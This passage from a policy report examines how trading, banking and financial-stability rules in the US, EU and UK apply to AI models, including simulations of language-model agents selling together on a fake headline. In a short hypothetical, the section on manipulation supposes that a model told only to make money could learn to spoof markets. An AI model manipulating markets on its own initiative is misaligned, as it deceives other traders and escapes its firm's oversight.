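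Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) said this was its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The trading loss was about 38 times the penalty, so firms already have a strong reason to prevent errors like this one. They have much less reason to worry about an error that costs each firm little, even if fifty firms make it at once.

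### Checks before every order

The SEC adopted the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in 2010. It covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) requires a broker's controls to reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject orders that have an unreasonable price or size or look like duplicates. The broker must keep the financial controls under its own "direct and exclusive control", so that a customer can't loosen them. Every year the broker must review its controls, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

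Knight checked orders before they reached the router, but did not compare the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. Its yearly certification did little to expose this gap. The chief executive did not notice a drafting error in the certification, which stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar error. In its reviews, Knight mostly confirmed that existing controls worked and did not look for missing ones.

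The rule applies to language models as written. In the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), staff say it covers all orders, whether a trader enters them or a computer generates them. The broker can therefore block an oversized order without knowing why the model placed it. But if a model misreads a company announcement and sells an ordinary number of shares at the market price, the order will pass every check.

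Brokers choose their own limits, using what SEC staff call "reasonable business judgment". The rule also lets them set finer limits "by sector, security, or otherwise", so a broker could cap the combined orders of customers who use the same model. But the rule does not mention such a cap, and the broker would see only its own customers' orders. The rule does not cover futures.

### Europe's tests and its kill switch

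The main European provision is Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's directive on financial markets. It requires firms to set trading limits, test and monitor their systems, and prevent them from contributing to a disorderly market (as reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 17 Algorithmic trading*, 2023). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2016) sets out the detailed requirements in a technical standard known as RTS 6.

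Before using or substantially changing an algorithm that leads to orders, a firm must test it away from the live market and have a designated person authorise it. The firm must record who made each material change, who approved it and when. Its systems must block orders with abnormal prices or sizes, and must disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a staff member turns it back on. Alerts about unexpected trading must appear within five seconds. The firm must also be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately, a capability called "kill functionality".

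Each year the firm must assess its own algorithms and controls and produce a report for senior management to approve. It must also check that its systems can handle twice the peak trading activity of the previous six months. A limit on repeated executions might have stopped Power Peg within moments, and a kill switch would have let staff halt trading before looking for the fault.

In February 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national supervisors, published non-binding guidance on how these rules apply to AI. Its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) states that a firm using another company's algorithm remains fully responsible for it. The briefing also advises firms to consider retesting after they retrain a machine-learning component or replace an outside provider, and to watch for small adjustments that add up to a large,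 untested change. A firm that rents a language model can follow this advice only if it knows when the supplier has changed the model.

ESMA also concludes that trading algorithms should be explainable and that firms must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. A language model will readily generate an explanation, but it may not describe how the model actually produced its output.

According to the briefing, trading is algorithmic if software decides whether to place an order, or sets its timing, price or quantity, even when a person approves the order. It is not algorithmic if the software only points out an opportunity and a person places the order without an algorithm. Fifty fund managers could therefore follow the same language model's mistaken advice without any of them having to test the model under RTS 6. US device law makes a similar exception for software that advises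 doctors, and both exceptions rely on a person to catch the software's errors.

After a flash crash in Nordic markets in 2022, supervisors reviewed firms' checks on outgoing orders and found that most firms had them, but practices varied and were not always robust. ESMA now stresses that limits must apply to a customer's whole order as well as to the pieces a router sends out. Knight's trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a size limit on individual pieces alone would probably not have stopped them.

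FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, included a new section on generative AI in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The section reminds firms that their existing duties apply to generative AI and discusses AI agents for the first time, according to *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a summary by the law firm Debevoise. Wang and Saxena's *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) reports that Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chairman 13 questions in June 2026 about "correlated trading decisions" and "herding behavior" by AI agents.

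### Stopping the whole market

A trading halt stops everyone at once, whoever made the mistake. The modern American halts largely date from the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when share prices fell about 9% and recovered within the hour. According to a joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, one investor's program sold futures worth about $4.1 billion at a pace set by trading volume, regardless of price. Other automated traders passed the contracts rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. Prices steadied after the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds.

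Two kinds of halt now apply to US shares. A market-wide circuit breaker stops all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close, with further halts at 13% and 20%. The other, Limit Up-Limit Down, covers individual shares. It keeps a large company's share price within 5% of its average over the previous five minutes, and pauses trading for five minutes if the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds.

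Suppose 50 firms each hold 40,000 shares of one company, priced at $100, and each firm limits its orders in any one company's shares to $5 million a day. All 50 use language models that mistake an accounting change for a loss, so each sells its $4 million holding. Every order is within the firm's limit, at the market price and not a duplicate, so the firms' own controls let them all through. If each sale lowers the price by 20 cents and no other buying raises it again, the 50 sales together lower it to $90.

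If the orders arrive within a minute, the price reaches the 5% limit after about 25 sales. Trading then pauses, and people have five minutes to read the announcement for themselves. No other control responds. Asking the same model again during the pause would probably not help.

If the firms sell one minute apart instead, even the pause does not start. The price falls by only $1 every five minutes, and the average falls with it, so the gap between them never exceeds about 60 cents. The price still ends at $90. The market-wide circuit breaker does not trigger either, because one company's shares barely affect the index.

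### How many agents make a crash

Wang and Saxena tested this kind of failure with decisions from real models. They told GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash that they held 300 shares of a company, and showed them an unsourced headline about an SEC investigation into its accounts. Luna sold in 77% of cases and the other two sold in every case. They nearly always sold all their shares. Without the headline, Luna never traded, DeepSeek often sold after steep falls if it was already losing money, and Gemini sometimes bought.

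They also replayed real hoaxes, including a fake press release that cut Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. All three models sold everything each time they saw it. But Luna usually held its shares and asked for confirmation when shown a false 2013 tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account. Gemini sold in only 28% of cases when the tweet named Barack Obama, as the original had, but in 96% when it said "the President" instead. The lower rate was apparently due to Gemini recalling the hoax rather than assessing the claim.

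Wang and Saxena then simulated an hour of trading in a stock worth $100 a share. Each agent held 300 shares, decided every four minutes, and bought or sold as often as the real models had. Other traders bought whenever the price fell below $100. A fall of at least 5% counted as a flash crash. With DeepSeek's decisions, the fake headline caused a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 30% with 150, 92% with 200 and 100% with 300. The other models gave similar results.

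Using all three models in one market made no difference to the crashes triggered by the headline, which still happened in 92% of runs with 200 agents. The models behave differently in other conditions, but they react to this headline in the same way. Varying the time between agents' decisions from one to ten minutes helped more. With that change, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, though 600 still crashed it in 97%.

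The simulated market was thin enough that selling $12 million of shares over ten minutes lowered the price by 2.6%. It took more agents to crash deeper markets. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents caused a crash in every run. That is about 1% of the AI-run accounts that the retail broker Robinhood reported in September 2026, although those 1,500 accounts would all have to hold the same share and follow the same model.

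The researchers then switched on one control at a time, with 400 agents following DeepSeek's decisions. Besides the fake headline, they tested two large sales by another trader, one that the market could normally absorb and one that reproduced the size of the 2010 crash. These are the average deepest falls in price:

| | Fake headline | Large sale | Sale like that of 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
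| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| US pause for single shares | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Agents need a second source for news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Limits on each agent's position and loss | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Automatic freeze on agents' orders after a sharp fall | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The exchange pause did not trigger in any of 300 runs with the fake headline. The orders arrived over four minutes, so the average price fell along with the current price, much as it does when the 50 firms sell a minute apart. The automatic freeze worked far better because it reacted within a minute to the first sharp fall and stopped all the agents for ten minutes, without waiting for any model to respond.

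Existing law does not require controls this strict. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm, but not to freeze trading whenever the market drops sharply. The simulated loss limit stopped any agent that had lost 3%, whereas firms in Europe and America choose their own thresholds. A drawback of the freeze is that it also interrupted trading in calm markets, on average 0.6 times an hour with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with 400 Gemini agents.

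A safeguard can become a shared cause of failure. When agents responded to a 3% loss by selling their shares, as an ordinary stop-loss order does, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 tests. Each wave of sales pushed more agents past the 3% limit. A stop-loss is prudent for a single firm, but it can turn a small fall into a collapse if every firm uses the same one. Wang and Saxena therefore recommend that an agent that reaches its limit stop trading and keep its shares.

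The headline crashes also depended partly on agents selling everything in one order. When each agent split its sale in two, 200 agents crashed the market in at most 17% of runs, but 400 still crashed it every time. Real firms often split large orders, and stronger models might be more sceptical of unsourced news. The exact number of agents needed to cause a crash is therefore less informative than how suddenly crashes went from rare to certain as agents were added.

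### When nobody chose the strategy

Market manipulation means deceiving other traders, for example by "spoofing", placing orders one intends to cancel to create a false impression of demand. Fifty firms that sell because of an honest mistake have not manipulated the market. But a language model told only to make money might learn that spoofing works, even if nobody at the firm had thought of it.

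US law usually requires a guilty state of mind. The ban on spoofing in futures markets covers orders placed with the intent to cancel them. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the Supreme Court held that private claims under the main securities fraud provision require an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud, though lower courts have also accepted some forms of recklessness. Using an algorithm is no defence for someone who designed it to deceive. In *United States v. Coscia* (2017), an appeals court upheld the spoofing conviction of a trader whose programmer had testified about what the trader asked him to build.

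If a model invents the strategy, no one can testify that they were asked to create it. Prosecutors would probably have to show that someone knew what the model was doing or recklessly ignored it. That is easier to show if the firm was warned and let the model continue. A regulator can also punish the firm for poor controls, as the SEC did with Knight, without showing that anyone meant to send the faulty orders.

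European law depends less on intent. Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, an order can count as manipulation if it is likely to give a misleading signal about price or demand, whatever the trader intended, unless the trader had legitimate reasons and followed accepted practices. Regulators can penalise a firm on this basis, but a separate directive requires criminal penalties only for serious, intentional cases. RTS 6 also requires firms to automatically monitor their own and their clients' trading for signs of manipulation and to generate alerts by the next trading day.

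Someone who spreads a false headline to profit from a fall in the share price is a manipulator under either system. They could sell a company's shares short, publish the story and let other people's models push the price down, without hacking any of them. The more similarly the models react, the more profitable this becomes.

If 50 firms sold at the same time, an investigator would also have to distinguish a shared mistake from a secret agreement. RTS 6 requires each firm to know which algorithm produced each order, and Article 17 of MiFID II allows national authorities to demand information about a firm's algorithms at any time. A supervisor could therefore ask all 50 firms which language model they had used, but would first have to suspect that the sales had a common cause.

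## The 2026 US guidance on bank models, which leaves out generative AI

Rules on automated trading mostly require checks on the orders that leave a firm. Bank regulators also want banks to check the models behind their decisions. This practice, called model risk management, covers how a bank tests, approves and monitors those models. From 2011 until April 2026, US banks followed guidance known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) then replaced it with SR 26-2, which does not cover generative AI, including language models.

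### One credit model, from inventory to monitoring

Suppose a bank builds a model to estimate how likely a small business is to default on a loan within a year, based on its sales, debts and payment record. The bank enters the model in its inventory, a record of the models it is using or developing. The entry might list the model's owner, purpose, data and known weaknesses.

Before the bank uses the model, it is validated, which means that people who did not build it test it. They check whether the design makes sense and whether the past loans used to build it resemble the loans the bank makes now. They also compare the model's predictions with what happened. If it gave 1,000 borrowers each a 3% chance of default, about 30 should have defaulted. If 60 did, the model underestimates the risk, and the bank should correct or rebuild it.

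A manager or committee then approves the model, perhaps only for loans under $500,000. Staff keep comparing predictions with results, because a model built on years of low interest rates may fail when rates rise. If the bank bought the model, the supplier may refuse to reveal its code or data. The bank should still find out what it can about the design, test the model on its own borrowers and keep checking its predictions.

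Both versions of the guidance depend on "effective challenge", which is critical review by people with the expertise, independence and influence to get a model changed. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7, 2011) warns against leaving this review to the model's users, who are less likely to question a result that benefits them. For example, a loan officer who earns a bonus on each new loan has little reason to report that the model approves too many.

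### How SR 11-7 became the reference for AI

SR 11-7 was a response to the 2008 financial crisis, according to *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion column in American Banker. Before the crisis, banks had relied on complex models that underestimated how closely losses would move together under extreme stress, and too few people had challenged them. A hospital makes a similar mistake when it wrongly assumes that a second opinion is independent of the first.

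The 2011 guidance defined a model broadly, as any quantitative method that used theories and assumptions to turn data into estimates, even if some of the data was expert judgement. A machine-learning credit score clearly met this definition, but a language model that wrote a loan memo did not, because the output had to be a quantity. In a footnote, regulators asked banks to control such qualitative methods rigorously too.

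Banks therefore already had inventories, validation teams and approval procedures when AI arrived, and it was natural to use them for AI too. In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association (CBA), a trade group, told the White House's science office that the principles should apply to banks' AI. It asked regulators to clarify how, which it preferred to a comprehensive overhaul (CBA, 2025).

### What changed in April 2026

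The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) limits the term "model" to "complex" quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories. It excludes spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules not based on such theories. A program that rejects every applicant whose debts exceed 40% of income would probably no longer count as a model.

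Banks can also match their effort to a model's importance, which depends on how much business relies on the model and what the bank uses it for. A model that helps decide $5 billion of loans needs rigorous testing. If a model predicts how many customers will visit a branch, the bank may only need to list it, monitor it and notice if it becomes more important. SR 11-7 also allowed for such differences, but SR 26-2 makes them central.

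The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to a smaller bank that uses many complex models. Smaller banks presumably buy more of their models than they build, so the banks most likely to share a supplier's errors are mostly outside the guidance.

Even a large bank can disregard SR 26-2, since failure to comply "will not result in supervisory criticism". SR 11-7 was also called guidance, but the *American Banker* column reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that it was legally a rule. Regulators can still act under SR 26-2 if poor management of model risk leads a bank to break the law or behave in an "unsafe or unsound" way, so a bank that skips validation risks action by regulators mainly once the consequences are serious.

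### The footnote on generative AI

In a footnote, the agencies call generative and agentic AI models "novel and rapidly evolving" and say they are "not within the scope of this guidance". They add that a bank's own risk management "should guide the determination of appropriate governance and controls" for anything the guidance leaves out. A bank should therefore still control its language models, but it can choose how. Other kinds of AI, such as machine-learning models for credit scoring, remain covered.

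The guidance can apply to only part of the process behind a single decision. Suppose the bank keeps its credit model but has a language model read each borrower's accounts and fill in the debt figure. The guidance covers only the credit model, although a wrong debt figure from the language model could change the outcome. A careful validation team would check where the credit model's inputs came from and so test the language model anyway.

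The main argument for excluding generative AI is that the old tests were designed for statistical models that give the same answer every time. The *American Banker* column supports the exclusion for this reason, saying that applying those tests rigidly to language models was creating uncertainty and slowing careful use of them. Another *American Banker* opinion column, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, suggests that the technology changes too fast for any fixed framework. It also credits SR 26-2 with recognising that banks run a risk by not using models.

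The first column objects that the agencies removed one framework without replacing it. Examiners will still ask how a bank tests and challenges its language models, and the bank will have to work out a good answer for itself. The gap also matters more as use grows, and Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026) quotes the OCC as expecting that banks may consider using generative AI more widely "for material financial decisions".

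State attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026). Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, because these could obstruct oversight of risks from AI.

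Rapid change is a good reason to avoid detailed rules, but SR 26-2 has few of them. It allows different tests for different models and sets no penalty for not following it. The agencies could have applied its general principles to language models and left the choice of tests open. The best counterargument is that banks tend to treat guidance as binding even when it isn't, so even flexible wording might have led them to use unsuitable tests on language models.

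### Where the usual tests strain

The validators of the small-business credit model could compare one kind of output with one kind of result, but a general language model has many kinds of output to validate. The same model might assess a loan and draft a reply to a complaint, and success at one task is little evidence of success at the other. Even for one task, rewording the instructions can change the answer.

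A bank can reduce this problem by validating each use separately. For example, it could keep the instructions the same, require a plain estimate of the chance of default, and run the model several times on past loans to see how much its answers vary. This resembles ordinary validation. The poor fit is worst for an open-ended assistant that staff can ask anything.

A supplier may alter or retire a model even after a bank has tested it carefully. If the model predicts whether borrowers will default within a year, the bank must wait a year to check the predictions, and by then it may be using a different version. Testing the model on past loans is quicker, but its training data may have included what happened to those borrowers. Tests of trading agents on past market data may have had the same problem. Business failures are often public, and a bank that can't see the training data can't rule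 out that it included them.

In SR 11-7, regulators asked banks to rigorously assess the data used to develop a model. In SR 26-2, they accept that suppliers of ordinary models may keep their data and methods secret, but still expect banks to learn about the development data and test the product's performance. Secrecy alone is therefore a weak reason to leave out language models, though a bank is probably more likely to learn which loans were used to build a credit score than which texts were used to train a language model.

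When a model's inner workings are hard to assess, SR 26-2 suggests comparing it with other models. This works less well for language models, because they make many of the same mistakes. An experienced loan officer who assesses a loan application without seeing the models' answers would probably be a more independent check.

### The request for information and the November framework

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied SR 26-2, said the three agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future". The request would cover model risk management in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. It would collect opinions and evidence but create no new duties. In July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consultancy CRA, still described the request as planned, and the agencies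 do not appear to have issued it by early December.

Regulators have meanwhile been asking banks how they use AI, both in writing and in conversation, according to unnamed sources cited in The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. The sources said regulators were not yet telling banks what to do. The agencies have also proposed new guidance on the risks of relying on outside suppliers, and in November they extended the comment period, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

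The OCC has partly filled the gap for the banks it supervises. On November 4 it published a framework to help its examiners assess generative and agentic AI (OCC, 2026). Following an executive order, the framework uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI in general, including the ordinary systems banks already use. The OCC says it prepared the document with the help of AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

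The framework ranks uses of AI by what could go wrong and how much control the bank gives the AI. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. This sensibly corrects the April definition, which leaves out simple rule-based software no matter what it is allowed to do.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that model risk principles "may be instructive" for these systems. Banks may need to change when they check a model, and how independent those checks are, if its answers vary or its supplier keeps updating it. But the OCC's framework sets no expectations for banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) adds that banks are not expected to assess themselves against the framework,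 although prudent banks will probably read the questions their examiners may ask.

State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, have taken a similar approach. According to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), the regulators' umbrella group has published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use.

### Britain's broader principles

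Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out its own principles in *SS1/23* (2023). The PRA expects banks to treat model risk as a discipline in its own right. The principles took effect in May 2024 and apply to firms with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold.

The five principles cover much the same topics as the US guidance. A bank should identify and classify its models, govern them, develop and use them properly, validate them independently, and limit the damage when they fall short. KYE Protocol's *PRA SS1/23 — Model Risk Management Principles for Banks*, a vendor's summary, notes that a British bank must make a named senior manager accountable for the whole framework.

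The PRA also differed on AI, telling banks to apply general principles instead of waiting for AI-specific ones. Finlay (2024), in *Model Risk Management in an AI-Driven World [SS1/23]* reports that the Bank of England relied heavily on SS1/23 when the government asked how it would supervise AI. Deloitte's *From principle to practice model risk management takes effect* finds no specific reference to AI or machine learning in SS1/23, whereas KYE Protocol considers such models explicitly covered. The PRA has since updated SS1/23.

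The UK approach avoids a gap in coverage, but it does not make a language model easier to validate. British banks, like American ones, cannot see the model's training data and have to deal with changes made by suppliers. Each bank also validates its models for its own purposes, so neither country's system would necessarily reveal an error that many banks share.

### Thirty banks that approve the same model

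Suppose 30 banks use the same language model to estimate from small firms' accounts how likely the firms are to default. The model overlooks debts disclosed only in the notes to the accounts. For the 1% of borrowers with such debts, it predicts a 4% chance of default when the true figure is 12%.

Each bank tests the model on 500 past loans, of which about five went to such firms. With a true default rate of 12%, about 53% of the banks would see no defaults among those five loans, and most of the others would see only one. No bank would have good reason to reject the model, and 30 competent validation teams could approve it.

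If the banks pooled their results, they would have 150 such loans and about 18 defaults, compared with the six the model predicted. If the model were right and defaults were independent, 18 or more defaults would occur less than once in 10,000 tries. Someone would still have to think of grouping the loans by where the debts appeared, but the pattern would be much easier to spot with 18 failed firms than with one.

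Both versions of the US guidance ask banks to consider "aggregate" risk, including data or assumptions that could make several models fail at once, but only among models within one bank. The OCC's November framework does not require a bank to add up even its own AI risks. SR 26-2 lets an outside party validate a model bought from a supplier, so several banks could rely on the same validator and repeat its oversights as well as the supplier's.

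Regulators could use the promised request for information to ask each bank which language models and versions it uses, and for which decisions. They could then identify the models that many banks share and test them on loans pooled from those banks. This would bring bank supervision closer to the work of bodies that monitor the whole financial system, such as the Financial Stability Board.

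## The Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board on firms acting alike

Finance has public bodies that look for risks no single firm can see. In Britain, this is the job of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC). The Prudential Regulation Authority, by contrast, supervises banks and insurers one by one. If 30 banks competently tested the same flawed credit model and approved it, the Authority might find nothing wrong at any of them. The FPC would have to notice that they had all made the same mistake.

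*Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), by the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), explains how AI could threaten the financial system. It warns that firms can do harm collectively even when each manages its own risks well, because they may lack the information or the incentive to consider their effect on everyone else. Its four main concerns are that lenders and insurers could share a flawed model, traders could take similar positions, a widely used AI supplier could break down, and attackers could use AI against financial firms.

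### From a shared flaw to fewer loans

The FPC imagines many lenders relying on the same open-source model components or data, which contain an unnoticed error. The lenders underestimate a risk and charge too little for it. When the loans go bad, several large banks lose money and cut their lending, or people lose confidence in the banks more generally. The FPC compares this with the 2008 crisis, when firms collectively mispriced risk and helped to fuel a debt bubble.

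The FPC gives no figures, but an invented example shows how the damage could spread. Suppose 30 banks each lend £10 billion to small firms. Each bank has £1 billion of capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, and lends at most ten times its capital. All 30 use the flawed credit model from the earlier example, which predicts that 4% of borrowers with debts disclosed only in the notes to their accounts will default, when the correct figure is 12%.

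If these borrowers account for 20% of lending and a bank loses half of each loan that defaults, each bank loses £80 million more than it expected. Unless it raises new capital, it must then cut its lending by £800 million, to £9.2 billion. Across the 30 banks, lending falls by £24 billion, or 8%.

If only one bank had used the model, its customers could have borrowed from the other 29. When all 30 cut lending at the same time, even healthy firms may struggle to renew their loans, and some may default as well.

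The result depends heavily on how many borrowers the flaw affects. If they made up only 1% of lending, total lending would fall by 0.4%. But their share might grow over time, because the banks would be lending to them too cheaply.

The FPC already has a tool that could limit the damage even if nobody had found the error. The committee makes banks hold extra capital, called the countercyclical buffer, which it can release in bad times so that they can take losses without cutting lending. In July 2026 it kept the buffer at 2% of banks' risk-weighted assets, which would be roughly £200 million for each bank in the example, well above the £80 million loss.

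The buffer would not help if the model instead overestimated a group's risk. The banks would lose little, but if one rejected a sound business, the others probably would too. The FPC recognises that shared weaknesses could leave some households and businesses without services.

### When traders have to sell together

Traders could take similar positions because they use the same few models or data sets. The FPC adds that they might also design very similar models independently, so buying from different suppliers would not necessarily make their positions differ.

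Similar positions are most dangerous when traders have borrowed to buy them. Suppose a fund buys £100 million of government bonds with £10 million of its own money and £90 million of loans, and its lenders won't let it hold bonds worth more than ten times its own money. If the bonds fall by 2%, the fund has only £8 million of its own left. It can then hold only £80 million of bonds, so it must sell £18 million. If many funds hold the same bonds, their sales push the price down further and force more selling.

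In 2026, after conflict broke out in the Middle East, hedge funds amplified movements in British government bond yields by cutting positions funded with borrowed money, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). The Bank does not attribute this to AI, but AI could make such episodes worse if it led more funds to choose the same positions.

The FPC also considers how AI might make markets safer. Better risk management could leave fewer borrowers exposed to a sudden market fall, and investment managers could use AI to tailor portfolios to their clients, making those portfolios less alike. For now, high-frequency traders and the hedge funds that rely on statistical models mostly build those models themselves, and they have found no technique that always works best. This gives them some reason to keep using different techniques, at least until one proves better than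 the others.

### Why the Bank now worries more about cyberattacks

The FPC's 2025 analysis drew on a 2024 survey of financial firms by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers and behave in markets. The most common use of AI, current or planned, was improving internal processes (72% of firms), followed by detecting fraud (64%). Of all AI uses, 55% involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. About half the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used.

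In April 2026 the FPC still saw no sign that firms were using the more advanced forms of AI in ways that threatened the financial system. But it expected the risk to grow, perhaps quickly, and asked the Bank and the FCA to do more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets.

The *Financial Stability Report* of July 2026 instead emphasised the risk from cyber and operational weaknesses. The FPC concluded that rapid progress in the most advanced models had significantly increased this risk. These models can find and exploit software flaws on a larger scale, so firms have to fix flaws faster and more often, and any hurried fix could itself interrupt a service.

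Correlated decisions by AI models receive much less attention. About three pages of the report's 16-page chapter on the most advanced models deal with effects beyond cyber risk. Another 14 pages cover the wider economic effects of AI, including the debt that pays for its infrastructure. In the report's summary, the FPC worries about investors with similar bets on AI companies all selling at once, but does not mention firms' models making the same mistake.

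This order of priorities makes sense because attackers can use AI against a bank that has never adopted it, whereas a shared lending error can do serious damage only after many banks have let models influence their loans. But an attack is usually noticed sooner than a lending error. A bank that underprices a loan today may not find out for years, and by then it and its competitors could have made thousands more underpriced loans.

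### The argument with Parliament

The House of Commons Treasury Committee, a group of MPs who scrutinise financial policy, accused the Bank of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI in financial services. It recommended that the Bank and the FCA run AI-specific stress tests. It also wanted the Treasury to bring the major AI and cloud companies under a supervisory regime for critical suppliers by the end of 2026.

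Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the criticism on April 1 in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). She listed the Bank's work with firms, including a joint AI Consortium with the FCA. The consortium is studying dependence on the same model suppliers and how AI could speed up contagion between markets. An industry group that the Bank co-chairs had published two scenarios of AI-assisted cyberattacks for firms to use in their own tests.

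Breeden agreed that stress tests were valuable but did not promise one devoted to AI. The Bank was instead studying a range of ways AI investment and adoption could affect the economy and financial markets, and adding AI to its cyber and operational tests. It was also working with foreign counterparts on simulations of AI agents trading together, much like the academic experiments, to learn when they herd. This research could also explore whether giving the agents different goals would make them less likely to amplify a crisis.

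"Wait and see" understates how much work the Bank has done, though it is more accurate for shared errors, where nearly all of the work has been gathering information. Breeden wrote that the Bank "will not hesitate to act when justified", but neither she nor the FPC's 2025 analysis specified how much use of AI, or how much similarity between models, would justify action. Without such a threshold, it is hard for MPs to judge whether the Bank is right to wait or is acting too slowly.

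The Bank's best defence is that few firms yet let AI make their most important decisions, and that rules written now could be out of date within a year. This is a better argument against detailed rules than against a stress test, which would help the Bank decide whether it needed rules without committing it to anything.

### Twelve practices for one firm at a time

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, is also governor of the Bank of England. In June 2026 the FSB published a consultation on 12 "sound practices" for financial firms that adopt AI (Financial Stability Board, 2026). Four concern the governance of the whole organisation, such as making a firm's board responsible for AI strategy. The other eight cover an AI system from selection to use, including data, testing, human oversight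 and outside suppliers.

The consultation's case studies show how these practices can help a single firm. *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (Freas, Werry and Simon, 2026) describes a large bank that built a machine-learning trading model and expected it to outperform its existing one. Tests showed that the new model did not do so consistently, that its training data did not represent live conditions, and that its complexity made it harder to evaluate. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one. Its tests could not have shown whether the new model would trade like its rivals' models.

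Another bank used generative AI to draft credit proposals, which cut the time for a first draft from more than a day to 15 minutes. But the tool extracted financial data correctly only about 80% of the time, so staff still had to check it. If many banks bought the same tool, their staff would all have to catch the same kinds of extraction error.

In the consultation's section on risks, the FSB warned of "homogeneous behaviours and correlated outcomes" when firms rely on the same models, data or infrastructure. But none of the 12 practices is about correlated decisions. The closest is the last, which is for each firm to manage its dependence on outside suppliers.

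Several people and organisations pointed out the mismatch. In a response to the consultation, Ekrem N noted that a firm can, with effort, map its own dependencies but cannot know what its competitors have built on, so it can't tell whether the sector relies on three suppliers or thirty. Better Markets, an American campaign group, argued that the FSB had treated correlated behaviour mainly as a by-product of shared suppliers, although similar training data and signals can also make firms buy and sell together. The AI Standards Lab's *Response to Consultation* argued that concentration should count as a risk to the quality of firms' judgements as well as to their supply of technology.

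Sergio F raised the risk of shared errors outside trading, in the detection of financial crime. For example, if many banks' models overlook the same pattern of transfers, a money launderer who gets past one bank can use the same method at the others. MSP Advisory's *Response to Consultation* warned that firms could also use the same models to check other models, which could let the same mistake through at many banks.

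The financial industry was more worried that the practices would become too strict. GFMA (2026), a trade association for global banks and other market firms, asked the FSB to keep the practices flexible and did not want them or the case studies to become prescriptive requirements. It also welcomed the FSB's recognition that not adopting AI can be a risk for firms.

The FSB published the final practices on October 15. There are still 12, and they remain voluntary, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). After the consultation, the FSB added material on AI agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers. Under the last practice, firms should now consider concentration in the supply chain, but each firm still does so for itself, so many banks could follow all 12 practices carefully and make the same lending mistake.

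This is partly because the FSB wrote the practices for boards and senior managers, who cannot supervise their competitors. A matching set for regulators could include comparing firms' models. The FSB would be well placed to write it, since its members are mostly financial authorities.

### Bailey's letter to the G20

On August 31, between the consultation and the final practices, Bailey wrote to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20. His most immediate concern about advanced AI was cyber risk, according to the Financial Stability Board's *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026). He asked governments to support the safe release of new models and urged financial firms to make sure they could recover from a cyberattack.

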